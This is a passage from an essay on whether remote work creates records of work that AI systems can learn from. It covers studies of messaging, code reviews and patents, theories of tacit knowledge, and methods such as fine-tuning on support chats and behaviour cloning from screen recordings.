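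The new messages went mostly to people the sender already knew well. Messaging rose by 20% between close contacts (defined by how often they had messaged before the trial) and by 6.3% between others. Yang and colleagues found a similar shift toward close contacts at Microsoft. This may make the messages harder for a machine to use, because close colleagues can leave out the background they share. For example, "Same as the Korean one, but without the discount" tells a teammate everything they need but is nearly useless to anyone else.

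*Is Hybrid Work the Best of Both Worlds?* (Choudhury, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller experiment in Bangladesh that randomly varied how many days employees spent in the office over nine weeks. Hybrid work led to more emails and a wider range of recipients. Only 103 employees took part, according to Bloom, Han and Liang, so the result deserves less weight than Trip.com's. Choudhury and colleagues also left the email result out of the abstract when they published the study in 2024.

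### Speech that software can turn into text

A call leaves a useful record only if software can capture what people said. Remote work seems to have encouraged companies to invent better tools for this. Bloom, Davis and Zhestkova (2021), in *COVID-19 Shifted Patent Applications*, searched the text of US patent applications for terms related to video conferencing, telecommuting and working from home. The share of new applications with these terms more than doubled between January and September 2020. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reported shares of 0.53% in January and 1.07% in July from the same research.

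Davis, Bloom and Codreanu (2026), in *Demand-Driven Technical Change*, extended the count to about 5.6 million applications and found that by mid-2025 the share was still about 50% above its pre-pandemic level. If the jump had come from companies hurrying to file inventions they had almost finished, the share would have fallen back within two or three years. The rise was concentrated in video conferencing, speech recognition and audio processing. Among applications classed as speech recognition, the share that mentioned remote work or its tools rose from 4.6% before the pandemic to 8.3% after it. One of these applications is Google's "Speech Recognition and Summarization".

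This evidence about the record is indirect. The researchers counted any application that contained at least one of 49 terms, so some of the inventions may have little to do with remote work. A patent application also doesn't show whether anyone uses the invention or what firms bought after going remote. Still, inventors paid more attention to speech recognition in connection with remote work, and speech recognition turns a spoken explanation into text that a language model can read.

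The same tools work in an office. A transcription program can transcribe speech from a microphone on a meeting-room table as easily as from a laptop at home. If remote work did speed up the development of these tools, it also helped make on-site conversations recordable, which narrows the difference between remote and on-site work.

### What engineers wrote when they sat together

Messages are only one part of the record, and some parts seem to shrink when people work apart. *Work from Home & Productivity* by Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2021) used company data on more than 10,000 skilled professionals at a large Asian IT services firm. When they began working from home because of the pandemic, they spent more time in meetings but received less coaching and had fewer one-to-one meetings with their supervisors. Bloom, Han and Liang object that the study had no control group, so some of the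 change may be due to the pandemic. The experiment with one office day a month is stronger evidence. The office day raised the number of calls that support staff handled and, as Lambert and Schindler report, increased communication between workers and their managers.

The most detailed test comes from the retailer's engineers. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one headquarters building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Whether a team was split often depended on chance, such as whether a nearby desk was free when a new member joined. When the offices closed in 2020, all the teams became equally dispersed. Emanuel and colleagues could therefore compare how feedback changed in teams that had shared a building with how it changed in teams that were already split.

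Engineers stored and reviewed their code on GitHub, a website for managing software projects, which kept the text, time and author of every written comment. Between August 2019 and December 2020, the researchers collected 174,014 comments on 29,809 changes by 1,055 engineers. While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9% more comments on each change than engineers on split teams. Most of the gap disappeared after the offices closed. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting near teammates raised written feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per change.

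The effect appeared in comments from teammates, whose distance from one another had changed, but not in comments from people outside the team. If teams in a single building had simply been working on projects that needed more feedback, they should also have received more comments from outsiders, and lost them when the offices closed.

Sitting together led to more writing because it made people more willing to ask. Many engineers preferred to ask for a review in person at their team's short daily meeting, and colleagues then typed their comments on GitHub. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their team also asked 48.4% more follow-up questions in the written reviews and received comments from a wider range of people. Nobody recorded the spoken requests, but the firm kept the written explanations they produced. Once people were at home, there were fewer of both.

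The comments that disappeared were also more useful than average. The researchers used the outside engineers' ratings to train a program to predict whether a comment was helpful, gave reasons, suggested something specific or was likely to change the code. Comments with these qualities fell by 21 to 23%, compared with 18.3% for all comments. The exact figures are uncertain because the program was right only 64 to 78% of the time on comments it had not been trained on. But comments of this kind would be especially useful for training a machine to write code.

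Emanuel and colleagues found that reviewers also mentioned other channels, such as the chat program Slack, less often when teams lost their closeness. This is evidence against the missing comments having moved to chat, but it doesn't rule that out, since the researchers counted mentions in reviews and not the chat messages themselves.

The result fits with Trip.com's better than it first appears. Trip.com's hybrid staff still spent most of the week beside their colleagues, so they kept the contact that leads people to ask for feedback, and they also typed questions to them. The retailer's engineers lost that contact completely when the offices closed. The two studies also measured different things, and a company could easily end up with both more quick questions in its chat archive and fewer careful explanations in its code reviews.

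Experienced engineers who sat near their teammates spent more effort helping them, so they wrote less code than experienced engineers on distributed teams. This gap disappeared when the offices closed and returned when they reopened. Working apart therefore gave the retailer more finished code from its most experienced engineers, but less written explanation of what made code good.

A remote worker can affect the record of people in the office. The retailer's teams had an informal rule that if one person had to join a meeting by video, everyone did. Although this moved their meetings online, teammates in the same building exchanged 14.5% less written feedback when even one member of the team was in another building.

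### Remote and recorded are different properties

Whether someone works remotely and whether software keeps a record of the work are separate matters, and all four combinations exist:

| | Software records much of the work | Software records little of the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Remote** | A programmer at home, whose code changes and review comments GitHub stores | A telephone interpreter at home, whose agency keeps only the time and length of each call |
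| **On site** | A programmer at headquarters, whose code changes and review comments GitHub stores | A paper-mill worker before computerisation, who judges pulp by touch and smell |

A programmer working from home leaves the same code history as one at headquarters, just as a remote support agent leaves the same tickets as her colleague at headquarters. If an AI system could learn programming from the remote programmer's history, it could learn equally well from the other's.

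An employer can also start recording work through its choice of software, without changing where the work is done. The control system began recording the work of Zuboff's mill workers, who still came to the same mill. The interpreter's agency could do the same by recording and transcribing the calls, if the clients agreed. She would still work from home, but her words could be used to train a machine to translate.

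Most jobs mix work that leaves a record with work that doesn't. The programmer at headquarters talks to colleagues at the daily meeting, and GitHub records none of that conversation. The interpreter does some of her work in writing, such as her invoices and a glossary of medical terms. The table also doesn't show how useful a record is for automation, and even a long record can be of little use. A year of login times would put an employee's working hours in the left-hand column, but it would teach a machine nothing about how to do the job.

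The questions that Trip.com's staff began to type are a clear case of the extra record that remote work can add. Remote jobs surely sit further to the left in the table, on average, than on-site jobs when those include waiters and electricians, but such workers differ from support agents in almost every respect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of working at home. The retailer's engineers did the same job in the same software, and the ones who sat with their teammates had the fuller record. Their code reviews from early 2020 would have given a machine more explanations to learn from than those of engineers whose team was spread across two buildings.

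## Tacit and codified knowledge

The retailer's code reviews contained explanations because colleagues typed them. About half of the comments gave no reason, though the reviewers presumably had one. Codified knowledge is knowledge that someone has put into words, figures or code that another person or a machine can use. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not stated or cannot state. The trace argument holds only if the record contains what a worker has to know, so it matters a great deal whether people have merely not stated their tacit knowledge or cannot state it.

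### Polanyi and Ryle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge" and summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". In a 1966 book, he gave the example of a familiar face, which a person can pick out among a million others, usually without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical paper, notes that Polanyi's phrase could mean either that people cannot tell everything they know at once, though they could tell any part of it if asked, or that some parts cannot be put into words at all. If only the first is true, a patient interviewer could eventually write a complete manual for any job.

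The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already separated "knowing how" from "knowing that" in the 1940s. "Knowing that" means knowing a fact, such as how many days a customer has to dispute a payment. "Knowing how" means being able to do something well, such as calming a customer who has missed the deadline. Ryle argued against the idea that skilled people act by first considering the right fact and then applying it. Choosing which fact to consider can itself be done well or badly. If doing it well required considering another fact, choosing that fact would require yet another, and so on without end, so at some point a person must be able to act well without considering a fact first.

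Some know-how can be written down, as in a good cook's recipes, and some facts stay unwritten, like a password that only one person remembers. But manuals are limited in the way Ryle argued, because a new support agent can recite the whole refund policy and still handle a call badly. Besides manuals, a digital trace contains thousands of calls and chats that somebody handled well, and these show know-how without stating it.

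### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from writing it down.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but people haven't done so. Someone may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that another person needs to hear it. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. For example, everyone in a finance team may know that one supplier states its invoices in the wrong currency, and correct them without comment. A new colleague might then pay one uncorrected because nobody thought to warn him.

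Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do without the person being able to describe how. In office work, an example is typing. Fast typists find the keys without looking, and they slow down if they think about the rules they learned as beginners. Collins holds that people could explain this kind of knowledge in principle. Polanyi's formula for cycling is that a rider tipping over at an angle α while moving at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v² ÷ α. No cyclist can work that out in time, but a robot with fast enough reactions might.

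Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living or working among its members. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how uneven an acceptable loaf can be, because that depends on what people around the baker accept. In an office, collective knowledge includes how late a reply can be before a client takes offence and how bad a piece of news must be before somebody interrupts the director. Both may change when the client or director changes. Collins thinks nobody can make this knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he accepts that someone may one day explain social life scientifically.

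In practice the three kinds usually occur together, and they feel alike to a learner. Collins found this in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. American laboratories had already built one and published instructions. No scientist built one from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had talked to someone with a working laser. One scientist who already had a working laser found it surprisingly hard to build another. At first, scientists did not necessarily know that the electrical properties of one wire, the top lead, mattered. Those who copied existing designs used a short lead and got a working laser without knowing why.

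*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises a good objection to this case. If nobody knew that the lead mattered, it is hard to see who had the tacit knowledge. The paper also objects that Collins classifies tasks instead of what people know about them, and argues that a typist's skill does not become less tacit because somebody has built a typing robot. This seems right as a criticism of a theory of knowledge, but Collins's focus is more useful for automation. An employer who wants a machine to type needs to know what the task involves, whatever goes on in the typist's mind. The laser case is also encouraging for learning from records, since scientists could pass on a vital detail by copying even though none of them could have explained it.

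### Knowledge that did not pay to write down

Economists have been more skeptical that some knowledge can't be put into words. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) argues that much of what people call tacit is merely uncodified. Its owners could write it down, but the cost is greater than the benefit.

Suppose an experienced support agent needs 20 hours to write a guide to spotting fraud, and the guide saves each new agent 4 hours of trial and error. Writing it saves time overall only if more than five new agents read it. A bank that hires fifty people a year will therefore have such a guide. A visitor to a bank with a stable team of four will not find one, and might conclude that fraud detection rests on intuition even though the agents could write down what they know.

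Cowan and his co-authors also described groups whose members know a rulebook so well that they no longer mention it. An outsider who listens to them hears only hints and shorthand, although the rulebook still exists. A machine trained on the group's messages would have the same difficulty, but giving it the rulebook might solve the problem.

AI increases the benefit of writing a guide and reduces the work involved. A guide that once helped a few new agents can now help a machine with every chat it handles, and software can draft the guide from transcripts. If Cowan and colleagues are right, firms should now be writing down much that they used to leave unsaid, and they have the same reason to do so in an office as in a remote team.

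Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) replied with three objections in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* First, they repeated Ryle's distinction, arguing that any account of codification has to separate knowledge about the world (know-what) from skill (know-how). Second, they argued that people can rarely write down a whole body of knowledge without losing something, and that most useful knowledge is a mixture of tacit and codified. Third, they rejected the assumption that codification is always progress.

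The objection about loss matters most for automation. Our support agent's guide might list ten warning signs but leave out how she weighs them when three are present and a fourth is missing. The economists' account fits Collins's relational knowledge very well, since people could write it down with enough effort and attention, but it fits collective knowledge much less well. A firm could pay someone to record how late a reply may be, but the answer would start to go out of date as soon as the relationship with the client changed.

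### Polanyi's paradox and the reply from machine learning

David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used Polanyi's remark to explain which jobs computers had changed. A programmer has to specify every step of a conventional program, so nobody can write one for a task if people cannot state the rules they follow to do it. Autor called this Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper. It explains why computers took over much bookkeeping and routine clerical work, whose steps were already set out in procedures, while managers and cleaners kept most of their tasks. A manager's judgement and a cleaner's way of moving around a cluttered room are easy for the person but very hard to specify.

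Autor also described two ways around the paradox. One is to simplify the surroundings until a machine needs no judgement, as when a company lays out a warehouse for robots. A bank does something similar when it replaces an open-ended conversation with a form that offers twelve reasons for a refund. The form would make automation easier even if the bank had deleted every earlier conversation, so the benefit comes from the channel rather than the trace.

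Machine learning infers a rule from examples, so nobody has to state it. Engineers give a program many situations, each paired with the right response, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it reproduces the responses. Face recognition, Polanyi's own example, is now done by software trained on labelled photographs, although people are no better than before at explaining how they recognise a face.

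If the reply from machine learning is right, codification is no longer necessary. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further, arguing that no number of if-then rules could ever capture a skill, because rules are discrete while many of the quantities in skilled action vary continuously and affect each other. On that view, learning from examples would be the only way to capture it. The paper aims this argument partly at Collins's claim that cycling is explicable, but the argument is weak against that claim. Polanyi's cycling formula is both explicit and continuous, so showing that if-then rules fail does not show that every written description fails.

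Philosophers disagree about whether a trained model has tacit knowledge of its own. Collins says that we should not speak of machines as knowing anything, because they do not share our social life. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge under the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, which concerns the causal structure inside a system. The bank does not need to settle this question, because it only needs to give the customer the right answer.

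### What the examples must contain

Learning from examples removes the need to state the rule, but the examples must still contain the signals that the expert used, or something correlated with them. A labelled photograph meets this condition because everything that identifies the face is in the picture, but records of office work often do not.

Call what the record shows *x* and what only the worker noticed *u*. Her decision *d* depends on both. A machine that trains on the record sees only *x* and *d*, so the most it can learn is how often each decision goes with each record:

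P(d | x) = Σᵤ P(d | x, u) × P(u | x)

The machine learns an average over everything missing from its data. Suppose 1,000 customers phone the bank to ask for a transfer, and their tickets look identical. In 50 of the calls, the agent hears a second voice telling the customer what to say, and she refuses. The bank keeps the tickets but not the sound. Since nothing in the tickets distinguishes the 950 approvals from the 50 refusals, the machine matches her decisions most often by approving every transfer. It then matches them 95% of the time but lets every fraud through. A million tickets would only make the estimate of the 5% refusal rate more precise. Recording the calls would help, because the machine could then learn from the second voice.

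A proxy for the missing signal may be enough. If 40 of the 50 coached customers had also added a new payee that morning, and hardly any uncoached customers had, the machine could catch those 40 without hearing their voices. It might catch some that the agent would miss, since she may never have noticed the pattern.

The imaginary support agent from the start of this discussion left two different kinds of gap in her record. Nobody wrote down her guess that a fraudster was coaching the man, but the chat contains both his odd phrasing and her refusal. With enough similar chats, a machine could learn to connect the two. Her phone call to a former colleague, about which of two rules the bank really enforces, left no trace. A machine could still learn from her later tickets which rule she followed, but it could not tell why she followed it, or notice that the bank had switched rules until her decisions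 changed.

### A test with mathematics tutors

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a machine can extract what experts leave unsaid. They used text conversations between tutors and pupils in first to fifth grade, each ending with a pupil's mistake. An earlier team had asked expert teachers how they would respond to each mistake. It had also interviewed four expert tutors at length and turned their explanations into a three-step guide.

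Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, each with the original novice's reply and the expert's, and asked it to write a guide to the experts' way of thinking. They also asked it to write one from its general training alone. They then had the model reply to new mistakes with each guide or with none, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and sounding human. Compared with no guide, the experts' own guide raised the average score by 0.47 points, and the guide drawn from the conversations raised it by 0.72.

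Some people with no experience of tutoring mathematics also received the guides. In a sample of 456, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The experts' guide reduced the gap to 0.43, and the guide from conversations closed it completely, to −0.09. This fits the finding that the AI assistant helped novice customer service staff most, since novices have the most to gain from learning other people's unspoken habits.

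Cho and colleagues read the results as support for Polanyi, but Collins's scheme suggests a simpler explanation. The guide drawn from conversations showed its clearest gain in care. It told tutors to start by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to finish with encouragement. The experts had also mentioned encouragement, but only as one option among ten. In Collins's scheme, this is relational knowledge, a case of mismatched saliences, because the experts could state the advice but did not see how much it mattered to stress it. The two guides did not differ reliably in usefulness.

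The guide GPT-4o wrote without any conversations did about as well as the one based on interviews with four experts. The model had already learned as much from general training as the experts managed to explain. The 320 examples added 0.28 points, so the record helped, but a tutoring company with no archive could still have got much of the benefit.

The test also favored the model, because the experts wrote their replies for the researchers after reading the same few lines of text that the model saw. They could not have relied on a pupil's tone of voice or on last week's lesson. Even so, the researchers had to discard 158 of their 280 test conversations, because the last four messages did not show which problem the pupil was trying to solve. Training examples drawn from ordinary records would lack such context too. GPT-4o also did the main scoring, though the findings held when other models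 did it.

### Scoring tacit knowledge and data separately

If examples can replace statements, tasks with much tacit knowledge but plenty of data might be easy to automate. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, published in October 2025, scored tacit knowledge and data separately for about 19,000 tasks in O*NET. Three language models, GPT o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each task and gave it 0, 1 or 2 on four questions:

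- Performance variance: how much do equally trained professionals differ at the task?
- Data abundance: how many digital examples of the task exist?
- Tacit knowledge: how much experience and judgement does it need?
- Algorithmic efficiency gap: how far does the human brain have an advantage, for example in handling objects or reading emotions?

A score of 2 always means most automatable, so a 2 for tacit knowledge means the task needs very little of it. Schaal averaged the four scores for each task, then averaged the tasks in each occupation, counting core tasks twice. A task with scores of 1, 2, 0 and 2 gets 1.25. If an occupation has only that core task and one non-core task, which gets 0.5, the occupation gets (2 × 1.25 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 1.0.

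Management, science and engineering had the highest exposure scores, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the lowest. Better-paid occupations scored higher overall but lower on tacit knowledge. That scale is reversed, so a lower score means the work needs more tacit knowledge. The tacit knowledge score was also the only one that tended to fall as the other three rose. People in occupations with many digital examples therefore tend to rely heavily on experience.

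That pattern describes a lot of well-paid remote work. Autor's paradox implies that the tacit knowledge should protect these jobs from automation, whereas the reply from machine learning implies that the data should make them automatable anyway. Schaal's index cannot show which is right, because it weights the two scores equally and so assumes that they partly cancel out.

The wage result is weaker than it looks because the models were instructed to judge tacit knowledge partly by whether entry-level or senior staff usually do the task. Senior staff earn more, so part of the link with wages comes from the definition. Seniority is also a poor measure of tacit knowledge. A tax specialist may need ten years to master rules that are all in print, while a new receptionist may calm an angry visitor using a skill that nobody has described.

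Like Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, the data scores don't reflect an employer's own archive, because the instructions defined them by how many examples exist online. On the question about the brain's advantage, tasks that people can do largely through digital interfaces get the highest scores, so remote work scores high partly because of how the scale was defined.

The scoring itself has problems. Gemini produced usable scores for only about 60% of tasks. It also rated nearly every job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, which may explain why pharmacy technicians were among the five most exposed occupations. The other two models agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.81, but models that learned from similar text can share the same mistakes. Schaal did not check the scores against human raters and relied on earlier evidence that people and models rate tasks alike. The lack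 of a human check is a particular weakness for tacit knowledge, because a language model has to judge from a written description how much of the work people cannot describe.

### What remote work does to each kind

Remote work affects Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge differently. Remote workers have to put some relational knowledge into writing. In the office, the new member of the finance team might have seen a neighbour correct the supplier's invoice. At home he has to ask, and somebody types the answer. The questions that Trip.com's staff began to send by message were largely of this kind. Collins says that people can make relational knowledge explicit a bit at a time, and a chat archive builds up in the same way.

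But an archive of answers covers only what somebody thought to ask, so the new colleague who does not know that the invoices are wrong will not send a message about them. Sitting together sometimes leads people to write more down, as it did for the retailer's engineers.

Somatic knowledge is rarely an obstacle to automating remote work, mostly because employers can make a job remote only if it needs little of that knowledge. A machine that produces text directly does not need what remains, such as typing. This makes remote jobs easier to automate whether or not anyone records them, so it supports the common-cause explanation but not the trace explanation.

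It is unclear whether remote work makes collective knowledge easier to automate. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, discuss physicists who decided to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves, relying on a sense of the field that they had built up mostly by talking within a closed group. Collins and Thorne argue that language models "cannot or do not currently" have access to such talk. If the models only lack access for now, remote work could change that, because a closed group that meets by video can have software transcribe every word.

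Collins would probably answer that a transcript shows a group's views on one day, while a member keeps up as those views change. An AI system that reads the firm's channels every morning would keep up to some extent. It would still miss what people say only when nobody is recording, which is when they tend to prefer to share their judgements of colleagues, clients and rivals.

If a fully remote employee who has never met her colleagues becomes good at her job, she must have learned what she needed to know about the firm through a screen or headset, or worked it out from what she learned that way. So the firm's collective knowledge can be passed on digitally, at least well enough for her job. Software may not have stored that knowledge, though, since she may have learned most of it from unrecorded calls. She also arrived with decades of experience of how people behave, and a machine has to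 get the equivalent from general training.

### Knowledge that never forms

Remote work may also reduce how much tacit knowledge workers acquire, leaving less for the digital record to capture. People acquire such knowledge by practising near someone more skilled, and the studies of the retailer and the Asian IT services firm both found less feedback or coaching once people worked from home.

Neither study measured tacit knowledge, but the results fit the idea that remote teams rely on what their members learned earlier in offices. If so, an archive from the first years after 2020 would be unusually valuable, because it would show people with office training working through recorded channels. Later archives would contain more work by people who had learned less from colleagues, and a machine trained on them would learn weaker habits.

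Automation could add to the shortage. If firms give junior work to machines, fewer people get the practice that turns them into experts. Schaal cites an estimate by the economist Enrique Ide that lost learning on the job could lower productivity growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. Ide's estimate concerns AI, not remote work, but both would reduce learning on the job.

Losing tacit knowledge does not clearly make remote jobs harder to automate. It gives an AI system less to learn from, but it also lowers the standard the system has to meet, because employers compare it with the staff they have. A support team that never learned to notice a second voice on a call, for example, has no advantage on that skill to offset the system's better performance on the rest of the job.

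## How AI systems learn from records of work

A record can hold everything a worker needed to know and still be useless for automation if an AI system cannot learn the work from it. Developers have four main ways of teaching systems from records of work, and each needs a different kind of record:

| Route | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Training on labelled conversations | The full text of each conversation and how it ended |
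| Imitating actions on a screen | What was on the screen and what the worker clicked or typed next |
| Looking things up | Documents and messages that a language model can read |
| Practising in a simulated workplace | Realistic software and files, and a way to score the result |

The imaginary bank could train a system on its chats and let the system search the bank's help articles. It could teach a system to imitate its agents' clicks only if it had also recorded their screens.

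### Conversations labelled by outcome

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers can then train it further on one company's conversations, a step called fine-tuning. If they label each conversation by whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, the model can learn which replies tend to lead to a good result.

Developers can also give some conversations more weight. Suppose the bank's best agents handle 20 of every 100 chats and ask a question before suggesting a solution in 80% of them, while the other agents do this in 20% of theirs. Then 32 of the 100 chats contain an early question. If the bank counts each of the best agents' chats three times, the share rises to 64 of 140, or 46%. The model then learns to ask early questions more often, although nobody has labeled these questions as helpful.

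Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a tool of this kind at a Fortune 500 company that sells software to small businesses. Its support agents answered technical questions from American business owners by text chat. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. An AI company built the tool by fine-tuning GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, on past chats labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to top performers' chats. The tool suggested replies and linked to the software company's technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore.

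The company tried the tool with about 50 workers in August 2020 and introduced it more widely that autumn and winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people were available to run the sessions, so members of the same team got access in different months. On average, 5% of a team had the tool in October 2020 and 70% had it by January 2021. The economists could therefore compare how agents' work changed after they got the tool with how it changed over the same months for agents without it. Their data covered 3 million chats and 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom got the tool.

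Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems an hour, a gain of 0.30 on an average of 1.97. They finished each chat faster and handled more chats at once. On average, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved did not change significantly. The 14% that Frey and Osborne cited in 2023 comes from the same study.

The gains depended heavily on skill and experience. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a small decline in quality. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, but those with more than a year in the job showed no gain. Agents with the tool performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way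 top agents work.

### Did the tool spread the best agents' habits?

If the tool passed on the habits of top agents, weaker agents should have begun to write more like them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how similar the two groups' chats were, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Similarity rose from 0.55 without the tool to 0.61 with it. For comparison, a skilled agent's own chats from before and after getting the tool scored only 0.67. Less skilled agents also changed their writing more than top agents did. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because a change in what customers asked about could also change the text.

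When software failures made the tool unavailable, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This was true of agents who had followed its suggestions closely, but not of those who had often ignored them. Failures were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that agents had learned something from the tool that they could use without it.

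The tool saved about 10% of the time on the most common questions, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest. Agents probably already knew how to answer the common questions, and the tool had few examples of the rarest. When it had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestions. These results are some evidence that the company's archive mattered.

But the study does not show how much of the gain depended on the archive, because no group of agents used GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Newer models might need the archive less. In Cho and colleagues' test with mathematics tutors, GPT-4o used only its general training to produce a guide about as good as the one based on expert interviews.

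The tool raised workers' output without replacing them. The economists calculated that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours, but they could not observe whether it cut jobs. Better support might also have led more customers to ask for help. Because GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, the study provides little evidence about whether a model trained on the same archive could now handle the chats alone.

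The strongest field evidence that AI can learn from records of work comes from customer-service agents, most of whom worked in offices in the Philippines rather than from home. The company they worked for had a full record of their conversations because they talked to customers by chat.

An archive can also become less useful once AI helps to write it. Top agents followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, which slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The AI company used those chats for further training, so the tool could eventually have learned mostly from its own suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the archive had become less useful, but their study covered only the first months of use.

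### Copying actions from a screen

Many office tasks consist of more than conversation. To issue a refund, the support agent has to find the customer's account, open the right payment, enter an amount and confirm it. Imitation learning can teach a system these steps from recordings of people doing them. The simplest form is behaviour cloning. The system receives many pairs of a recorded situation *x*, such as a picture of the screen, and the action *a* that the worker took next. Training adjusts the system's own probabilities, written π(a | x), to make the recorded actions as likely as possible:

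maximise Σ log π(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Ordinary screen videos do not include a list of clicks and keystrokes. Developers can work these out with an inverse dynamics model, a program that compares the screen before and after a change and infers what the user did. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* explains that if a "K" appears on the screen, the user probably pressed the K key. Pasted text is harder, because the program may have to look back several minutes to find where the user copied it.

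Developers first train the inverse dynamics model on a small set of recordings with known actions, then use it to label the actions in a much larger set, and finally train an agent on the labelled recordings to predict the next action. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes how OpenAI used this method in 2022 to train a system to play the video game Minecraft from internet videos. Standard Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, trained its inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of recordings by contractors and then used it to label 11 million hours of video.

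Its agent learned mouse movements and menu use better from the inferred labels than from the contractors' recordings. It learned typing and tasks involving words more slowly, which the company attributes to labelling errors. This is a drawback for office work, much of which is typing. *Agentic World Modeling* adds that errors in inferred labels build up in unusual situations, where correct examples are most needed. An employer that logs clicks and keystrokes directly, as Meta does in its programme, avoids these errors.

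In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 39,000 YouTube tutorial videos and obtained 1.52 million steps. They trained a small model on these steps and then on demonstrations that people had recorded. It completed 15.8% of the tasks in a test of desktop computer use, compared with 9.3% for a model trained on the demonstrations alone. Both scores are low by current standards, but the gain shows that screen videos without a record of clicks can help train an agent.

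The videos did not include a written reason for each action, so Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 write one based on the action, the screen before and after it, and a transcript of up to a minute of speech on either side. People making tutorials usually explain what they are doing. A screen recording of a support agent working silently at home would have no such explanation, so a model would have to guess her reasons from the screen alone.

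### When identical requests get different answers

Sometimes the recording leaves out the reason for a decision. Suppose 100 refund requests look identical in the bank's records. The support agent approved 60 of them because those customers gave her a good reason in phone calls that the bank did not record, and she refused the other 40.

A clone trained on these records learns that a request of this kind has a 60% chance of approval. If it copies that rate, approving each request with a probability of 0.6, it agrees with the agent this often:

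0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

On average it correctly approves 36 requests and correctly refuses 16. It also refuses 24 customers who had a good reason and pays 24 who did not. A clone that always picks the more common decision would approve everything and match the agent's decision 60% of the time, but it would pay all 40 refunds she refused.

As with the coached customers who asked for transfers, more records of the same kind would only make the estimated rate more precise. The average training loss, which measures how low a probability the clone assigns to the agent's actual decisions, cannot fall below −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67. It could fall to zero if the record contained enough information to determine every decision. *RAIL* (2026) calls this kind of limit an "irreducible imitation gap".

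If the record included a box that the agent ticked whenever a customer gave a good reason, the clone could match every decision. If she ticked it in only 50 of the 60 cases, the clone would get those 50 right. Among the other 50 requests, she approved 10 and refused 40, so a clone that approved 20% of them at random would get 34 right on average. Overall, it would agree with her 84% of the time, up from 52% without the box.

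Researchers have also found elsewhere that a system can do worse than the expert it imitates when it lacks information the expert used. In an example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a system learns to drive from pictures, but the human driver also reacts to car horns, which pictures cannot capture. Every rule based on the pictures scores 0.5, compared with the driver's 1. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) describes a program that learned which patients to accept by imitating an expert that already knew which patients would arrive later. The program had to decide without that knowledge, which made its decisions worse however well it learned.

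Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that cloning normally assumes the learner can see everything the expert used. They work out when a learner that can't see everything can still imitate the expert, given a diagram of what influences what. Sometimes the rest of the record reveals the missing fact, as the newly added payees did for most of the coached customers. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) shows that a learner can use the history of a task to infer part of what the expert saw.

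A system that handles live requests can also ask the customer for a reason, an option missing from the old records. This ability depends on the channel, so a bank with no archive could use it just as well. Training on the archive might even discourage asking, because a model trained only to imitate the tickets would never have seen an agent do it.

### How small errors grow

A task on a computer can take dozens of steps, and a mistake at one step can affect the rest. Suppose an AI system trained to imitate recorded work makes an error on 1% of steps, independently. It would complete a 10-step task without an error about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 90% of 100-step tasks without an error, it would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

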